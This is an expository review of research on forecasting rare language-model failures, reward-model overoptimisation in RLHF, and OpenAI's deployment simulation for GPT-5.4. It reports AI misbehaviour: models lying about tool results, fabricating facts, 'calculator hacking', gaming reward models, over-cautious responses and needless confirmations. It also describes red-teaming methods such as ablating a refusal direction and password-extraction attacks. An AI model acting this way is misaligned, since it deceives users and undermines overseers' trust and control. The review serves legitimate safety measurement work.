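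For a language model, the starting condition is the user's query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a model's behaviour on a few hundred or a few thousand queries to forecast its behaviour on a very large number. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than looking for failures directly. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

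The forecast extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that among the highest scores, the fraction S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a straight line for many distributions. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores. One query in n should then score above −(log n + b)/a, and this value is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

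The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. We would therefore expect a model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 queries to meet, among 100,000, one that it answers harmfully 10% of the time.

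Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a lot. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

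In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked each for a key piece of information. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases where no test query produced that information more than half the time but a later query did.

The method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. But they note that attackers may adapt to a new model, and that people may use models in new settings as capabilities change. They didn't test how accurate the forecasts remain under such shifts.

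### Why the extrapolation can fall short

The forecast can be wrong even when both sets of queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

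The forecast's error has three sources. The random selection of test queries usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the highest scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If future queries include a rare kind that is missing from the test set, the forecast tends to be too low, because the line describes only the common kinds.

To study kinds of input that are missing from the test set, Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, but a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When they also drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

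They also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes once the number of queries is large enough. For example, a new kind of request that makes up one query in a million would barely affect an overall comparison of old and new traffic, but it would appear 10,000 times in ten billion queries.

To fix this, they fine-tune the model so that the straight-line forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the WildChat prompts. It also worked when test and deployment prompts differed, but only because the training included samples of the deployment prompts. A developer can't collect such samples for new kinds of requests before release.

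### Rare answers to a single query

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling answers is expensive when harmful ones are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with a less safe version of the model, which plays much the same part as the weaker checkpoints in the humanoid task. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing requests, and partly remove it. The altered model gives harmful answers more often, and each of these counts with the weight

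w = p_original(answer) / p_altered(answer)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Here the weights apply to the answers instead of the starting conditions, so the weights for each token multiply together. To keep the product manageable, Angell and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities at each token, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

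The tests covered five models and 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The new method came close to the estimates from 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This comparison is weak for the rarest behaviour, because 10,000 answers contain only about one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

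Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. They train the altered model to produce the event more often, and hold it closer to the original when the weights become unstable. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. They tested only two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters. They also describe how the failure in the last column of the table above can occur in language models. If the altered model rarely writes some of the harmful answers that the original would give, the estimate can collapse, even if the altered model writes plenty of other harmful answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation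 in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model and devotes more of the compute to promising partial answers.

Even a precise estimate for one query may not hold when another user words it differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

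They therefore also estimated the risk across many queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of test queries are above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries is above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The predictions were accurate when the researchers split the 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the rest. But this was an easy test. If they split individual rewordings, as their description suggests, almost every original request had rewordings in both parts. Unlike the straight-line forecast, this formula also gives zero chance of finding a risk higher than the highest in the test set.

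Like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, the formula assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The choice of distribution can greatly change the answer. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificial prompts make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and found that the results varied substantially with the method of generating the prompts. The researchers describe their figures as controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

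Angell and colleagues say it would be extremely valuable to model the safe prompts people actually send and estimate risks from them. For conversations with several turns, they propose a simulated user who reacts to each answer. The weights would still involve only the two models' probabilities, because the simulated user would respond to a given conversation the same way whichever model wrote the answers. The simulator would supply only the user's later messages, and the opening requests would come from existing data. If real users of a more capable model ask for different things, the weights would not correct for that difference.

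## Reward models that judge a policy they were not trained on

Nobody can read every answer a language model writes during training, so developers use a reward model to score them. The reward model usually learns from answers by an early version of the policy, and the policy then changes. Since the policy's outputs are the reward model's inputs, those inputs shift even if the prompts stay the same.

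### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. It usually has three steps.

1. Developers train a language model to imitate example answers. This gives the first policy, π₁.
2. The first policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. A reward model R learns to predict their choices.
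3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that people prefer one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. In the third step, the policy maximises the average of

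R(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₁(answer)]

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from π₁, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures the distance between the two policies in nats. At 8 nats, an answer from the new policy is typically about e⁸, or 3,000, times as likely under that policy as under π₁.

If the penalty is too weak, the policy may learn to write answers that score well but people don't like, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how the score can keep rising while people's true preference for the answers levels off or falls. It credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with studying this. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, so they could easily check the true score of any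 answer.

### Early experiments, 2017 to 2022

Reward models had this problem before they were used to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward model that learned from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They started with clips from an untrained policy and kept collecting comparisons, at a gradually falling rate, as the agent learned.

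To find out whether the comparisons collected later in training mattered, Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all of them at the beginning. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, so labelling mistakes can't explain the results. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. They explain that the states the agent visited changed during training, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most of the points, so its clips presumably contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

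With language models, the benefit of fresh comparisons depended on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in two ways. In the offline version, people compared only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they also compared the current policy's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy trained. Labellers from the same company that had supplied the training comparisons then chose between the two final policies' outputs.

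| Task | Maximum output | Comparisons for training | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue a story cheerfully | 24 tokens | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story vividly | 24 tokens | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarise a Reddit post | 75 tokens | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarise a news article | 75 tokens | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) Some of the difference on summaries may be due to chance, because training runs varied a lot. On the Reddit posts, the online policy trained with 60,000 comparisons won only 40% of the time against one trained with 30,000.

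Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may not have needed fresh data because they require so little data overall. Another likely reason is that the summarising policy changed its behaviour more during training. The share of its summaries that began with the first three words of the source rose from 1% to 28% for Reddit posts and from 10% to 78% for news articles. Whether a sentence sounds cheerful depends largely on words the original model already used. A summary also has to be accurate, and the offline policy's summaries often weren't.

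Collecting new comparisons can't correct a mistake that labellers keep making. The online policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. Collecting labels continuously had made their quality harder to monitor, so the researchers recommended a batched process in which a developer trains the policy against a fixed reward model, collects a new batch of comparisons of that policy's outputs, retrains the reward model and repeats.

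Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did something similar at Anthropic with a model of 52 billion parameters. They collected comparisons of helpfulness from three sources:

- 44,000 from the initial model
- 52,000 from a system that wrote several answers, usually 16, and kept those that an early reward model scored highest
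- 22,000 from RLHF policies, which the researchers updated roughly every week for about five weeks

A reward model trained on all three sets predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Because it was trained on all three, missing data alone doesn't explain its lower accuracy on the better answers, which are also harder to tell apart.

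The strongest evidence that fresh data helps is a controlled experiment. The researchers trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another with about 15,000 from each of three sources, keeping the total and all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Better labels in the later data may have contributed to this result, because the crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

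The reward model saw few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and collecting more data in the same way would not have fixed this. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn, which steered conversations in a bad direction. Early policies scored near the top of the range for harmlessness by giving exaggerated responses, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The RLHF policies that the researchers later updated every week supplied no comparisons on harmful requests.

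### When unlimited data give the wrong reward model

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why more answers from the first policy may not help. They assume the reward model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters would reproduce people's preferences exactly. The best setting is then a compromise that depends on which answers are common in the data.

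Suppose the true reward for an answer of x hundred words is 6x − x², which is highest at 300 words, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. For simplicity, people give each answer its true score instead of comparing pairs. Short answers are 100 or 200 words, equally often, and long ones are 400 or 500 words, equally often. The first policy writes short answers 99% of the time and long ones 1% of the time. A later policy writes long answers 99% of the time and short ones 1% of the time. The table shows the best-fitting lines, given unlimited data.

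| Length in words | True reward | Line fitted to the first policy's answers | Line fitted to the later policy's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| 200 | 8 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| 400 | 8 | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 14.0 | 5.4 |

The line fitted to the first policy's answers is nearly right for short answers. It rises with length, so training pushes the policy towards longer answers, which are better up to 300 words. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Adding another million answers from the first policy would give the same line. A reward model that could represent the true reward curve would avoid the problem here, but with limited data, even a flexible model may be wrong about answers that were rare in its training data.

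### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model without collecting anything new, by giving each old comparison an importance weight. If π is the current policy and A and B are the two answers, the weight is

w = [π(A) · π(B)] / [π₁(A) · π₁(B)]

Both policies have the same prompt frequency and the same human choices between A and B, so these cancel out of the weights. In the example, a long answer has a weight of 99 and a short one has a weight of 1/99. With unlimited data, the weighted fit gives exactly the later policy's line.

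A finite dataset may have too few long answers. Among 1,000 answers from the first policy, only about ten are long, and the weighted line depends almost entirely on those ten. Real reward models learn from pairs, and a pair of long answers would have a weight of 99², or 9,801, but would occur only once in 10,000 pairs.

The corrected line now overestimates the reward for short answers, giving a 100-word answer 14.0 points when the true reward is 5. An unconstrained policy would therefore return to very short answers. To prevent this, the researchers also change the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the first one, which keeps the policy where the new reward model is accurate. Ideally, they would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would take too much computation, so they retrain it after every 100,000 training samples.

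The main tests of the method used summaries of Reddit posts, with a gold reward model in place of people. With standard training, a policy with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Two corrections during training raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Three other models gained between 9 and 28 percentage points in single runs, but the gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

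Much of this improvement may not come from the reweighting. In one run, standard training achieved 59.6%, changing only the KL penalty achieved 67.5%, and the full method achieved 71.7%, so the penalty change alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary too much to be useful, so the researchers capped each one at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was therefore about 1.002, and a comparison that had become 10⁶⁰ times less likely would still have a weight of 0.87. The main experiments are thus only a weak test of the theory behind the correction.

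The full correction has limits that no choice of settings can remove. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so the coverage condition holds in theory. But weights can't make up for a kind of answer that is missing from all 278,496 pairs in the dataset. The upper limit on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it loosens as the policies diverge. Like other importance weights, these can be computed only once the policy to be judged exists.

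### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

Collecting new comparisons can fill gaps that weights can't. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of batched collection with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model chose the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They varied what each round kept from the earlier ones.

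Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, most clearly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting point. Using only the newest comparisons, or an equally small sample from every round, also helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero with all three approaches. The pooled dataset was then four times as large as the other two, so its advantage may come from quantity as much as from variety.

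Averaging the reward models' scores or parameters worked no better than using the latest reward model. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of 160-million-parameter reward models, or taking the lowest score, worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The most reliable starting point for the policy in each round was the first policy. When each policy continued from the previous one, training could not undo the overoptimisation of earlier rounds, and the average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Starting partway between the first policy and the previous one gave steady improvement but did not match restarting from the first. During training, a restarted policy again gives the kinds of answers its predecessors gave, which may be one reason pooled data worked well for it.

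Ackermann and colleagues did successfully continue from the previous policy. They used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. These values aren't strictly comparable because the two studies' reward scales may differ, but the stronger penalty probably kept the policy from developing behaviors that were hard to train away.

Most of the gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiments flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Ackermann and colleagues saw similar flattening without new data. In one run, the win rate rose from 71.7% with three reward models to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five.

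Within each round, the reward model's scores at first got closer to the gold scores, then drifted away again as the policy moved beyond the answers in the latest data. Ideally, the rounds would end with a reward model that stays the same when a developer trains a policy on it, collects comparisons from that policy and retrains the reward model on them. Wolf and colleagues note that the usual guarantees of reaching such a point don't apply, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy.

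### Keeping reward models current

Several methods update the reward model while the policy trains. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses answers from the current policy to improve the reward model at every training step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, which change as the policy does. Both approaches adapt quickly, but a reward model that can recognise a new answer may still fail to predict how people would judge it.

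In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes experiments, and another uses records of earlier experiments to predict how well the new ones will turn out. Training favours proposals with high predicted results, but the records may not cover some of them. The system therefore runs some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals from time to time and adds the real outcomes to the records. This should catch proposals that the predictor overrates, but good proposals that it underrates may never be run.

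But a fixed judge doesn't always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a judge through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The judge had not been calibrated on answers from the policy, a small language model called Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy never learned to inflate its score. However, 100 steps is a short run, and correctness is a narrower target than human preference.

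Reward models can also transfer between models of different sizes. Bai and colleagues trained reward models almost entirely on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, then used them to train policies more than fifty times smaller. The small policies improved, though their training was less stable. Developers usually face the opposite problem, where the reward model has to judge a policy stronger than the models whose answers it was trained on.

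*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) attributes the mismatch between a reward model's training data and its later inputs partly to different prompts and partly to the new policy's answers. Most of the experiments above kept the source of prompts fixed, so they mainly provide evidence about the effect of the new policy's answers. Collecting new comparisons on old prompts would do little to prepare a reward model for requests that nobody has made before.

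### Predicting more than one step ahead

In one respect, a developer can calculate a policy's outputs before training it. If training fully maximises the score minus the KL penalty, the resulting policy is

π*(answer) ∝ π₁(answer) · e^(R(answer)/β)

With β = 0.5, if one answer scores two points higher than another, optimisation multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e⁴, or about 55. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this relationship to connect errors in a reward model with the regions that the optimised policy will favour. A developer could draw many answers from the first policy, weight each by e^(R/β), and see roughly what the trained policy would write.

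Ziegler and colleagues did this for cheerful story continuations, using an automatic classifier as the reward. After two million training samples, their trained policies still fell well short of the calculated optimum, though longer training largely closed the gap. They could not draw enough samples to calculate the optimum for policies far from the original. The number needed grows roughly like e raised to the KL divergence, so 8 nats takes thousands of samples and 50 nats takes more than 10²¹. Some of Wolf and colleagues' policies moved more than 200 nats.

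The formula also takes the reward model as given. Collecting new comparisons in rounds, like DAgger or releasing a model in stages, keeps the data close to the next policy. But each new reward model depends on how people judge answers that the previous policy has not yet written. In the straight-line example, answers would start to get shorter once the policy wrote mostly long ones and the developer retrained the reward model on them, but a developer who extrapolated from the first reward model would predict ever longer answers.

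## Forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2

When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it had a long record of what people had asked its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. (Both models reason in writing before they answer, and there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking.) In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI used this record to forecast how often the new model would misbehave, a method they call Deployment Simulation. The inputs came from ChatGPT users, so they could change when the model did, unlike the tracks and starting poses in Uesato and colleagues' tests, whose distribution the researchers fixed.

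### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. Sample prefixes. From the old model's recent traffic, the developer picks user messages at random, keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes the rest.
2. Regenerate the reply. The candidate model answers each prefix in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. Audit the replies. An automated system searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
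4. Freeze the forecasts. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes a grading prompt for each, and counts how many of the simulated replies the grader flags. That share is the forecast, and it can inform the decision to release.
5. Score the forecasts. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

To see what can go wrong, let h be a prefix, d^old(h) and d^new(h) its frequency in the old and new models' traffic, and p(h) the chance that the candidate's reply to it shows a given misbehaviour. Then

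forecast = Σ d^old(h) · p(h)

actual rate = Σ d^new(h) · p(h)

The candidate writes every graded reply, so the developer doesn't need importance weights or a guess about how the candidate will respond. If the replay environment is faithful and the sample is large, only a change in the prefixes can make the forecast wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves only when asked to check a spreadsheet, and then in 1% of its replies. If such requests make up 1% of the old traffic, the forecast is 10 bad replies per 100,000. If they make up 3% of the new model's traffic, the actual rate will be 30 per 100,000.

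The old prefixes contain users' requests to GPT-5.2 and, except at the start of a conversation, its replies. If GPT-5.2 misread a question, the next user message may be an irritated correction, and GPT-5.4 then has to respond to a mistake it might not have made. In deployment, GPT-5.4 would see fewer of those complaints and more follow-ups to its own answers. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses problems that build up over several of GPT-5.4's own turns. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

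### What the researchers measured

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split evenly between GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers also used the older conversations to make retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information before using them. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from developers' own applications. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary typed conversations in ChatGPT.

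Eleven of the 20 tracked categories cover harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine mostly cover deceptive conduct, such as misstating what a tool returned or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and its mistakes affect both the forecast and the observed rate. If it were too strict by a constant factor, both rates would be too high, but a good forecast would still look good.

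The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first assumes that each rate will stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The second uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these far more often than in normal use, so for each category the researchers fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, between the failure rate on these prompts and the rate in production. They used this line to convert GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts into a production forecast. Each line was fitted to only three points (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), and the method was available for only nine categories.

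To compare methods, they used a standard measure of how surprising the outcome is under a forecast. If a forecast gives a rate of p and the observed rate is k, the loss is

loss = −[k · log p + (1 − k) · log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals k. They averaged the difference in loss between two methods over the categories and tested whether chance could explain it. The test reverses the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination, 512 of them for nine categories, and counts how many give an average at least as favourable as the real one. Twenty-four of 512, for example, gives p = 0.047.

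### Two registrations and two corrections

OpenAI published some forecasts with the model in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), including an estimate that 99.9534% of its replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues also publicly preregistered a full set of forecasts and tests before seeing the results. They filed the first version on 6 March, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

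They found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the hard-prompt method less accurate, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version of the analysis | Categories where the simulation beat the previous rate | p | Categories where it beat hard prompts | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
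| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation was therefore no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, and its average loss was slightly higher. Its advantage over the hard prompts looks more convincing, but the researchers corrected that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say it should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts made before the release did not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 either.

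Three of the nine categories account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts. In two of them, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts. For non-violent crime, the fitted line therefore put its production rate of bad answers at 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 12.0 and the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, where no model in the comparison had failed any of the prompts, the estimate from the hard prompts was 0.1, compared with a simulated rate of 1.3 and an observed rate of 4.6. A larger or harder set of prompts might have done better, but someone would have to keep making it harder as models improved, which isn't necessary with ordinary traffic.

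### Large changes and small ones

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers simulated both the old model and the new one, then compared the two simulated rates. Across the three releases and nine categories, production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the hard prompts.

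Only 4 of those 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest come from the retrospective forecasts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses again come from the extremism prompts, where every model scored the same and the researchers counted the tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7, a much smaller lead. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

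The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the success rate as 92% but doesn't mention that this figure covers only large changes. Over all 27 cases, the rate was 74%. A developer who sees a forecast doesn't yet know whether the real change will be large, so 74% is a better guide to how far to trust the predicted direction. A large predicted change presumably deserves more trust than a small one, though.

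The same selection makes the simulation look better in the comparison with the previous rate. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast guarantees an error of at least 1.5 times in the first group and a smaller error in the second. Still, developers most need warning of large increases, and a forecast of no change can never provide it.

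The table gives some of the individual forecasts, in replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
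| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5 times. The strong correlation between forecast and observed rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, is also weak evidence that the simulation helps. Fabricated facts are far more common than extremism whichever model is answering (about 300 times as common for GPT-5.2 and 70 times for GPT-5.4), so any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

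### Lying about tools and calculator hacking

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer relying on GPT-5.2's rate would have had no warning of the increase. Users and their requests hadn't changed enough to matter. The increase came from how the model responded to them, which the simulation can measure.

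In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that it would almost disappear with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate. A developer who trusted this forecast would have dismissed a growing problem.

These two cases and fabricated facts also dominate the average loss, because the measure gives more weight to common behaviours and large misses. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancels its loss on fabricated facts, where it predicted that the rate would halve but the rate rose. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. With only 20 categories, one or two bad forecasts can decide the overall result, so p = 0.66 is no evidence that the method works and only weak evidence that it is useless.

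Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from this period. Their automated audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the real release. That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what the audit should find, and the behaviour was fairly common. This one success doesn't establish how often the audit would miss misbehaviour.

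The registered prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misalignment would appear more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and an audit of the real conversations found none. The threshold follows from the sample size, because a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more.

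### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. That gave them three rates for each category:

- A, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's prefixes in the simulation (the forecast)
- B, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.4's prefixes in the simulation
- C, from GPT-5.4 answering real users

The error in the forecast is then a product of two parts:

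A/C = (A/B) · (B/C)

A/B measures the effect of using old prefixes, because A and B come from the same model in the same simulated environment. B/C measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real product, because B and C come from the same model and the same period. The two effects can partly cancel. For example, if A is 20, B is 40 and C is 30, the old prefixes halve the rate and the environment raises it by a third, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

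With a perfect environment, B would equal C, only the first part would remain, and the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and more if the two parts were in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the other large errors.

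They suspect that the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a difference they say they have since removed. Tools are a harder problem. A web search may return different results a month later, and a connection that failed in the original conversation may work in the replay. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so it was presumably more sensitive to such differences than, say, hate speech. (For coding agents, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses.)

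A developer can't calculate B before release, because the new model has no conversations yet. But replaying the old model on its own prefixes gives an early estimate of the environment's effect. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. If the simulation understated GPT-5.4's rate by the same proportion, correcting the forecast of 36.5 gives 36.5 × 56.0/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the observed 63.4.

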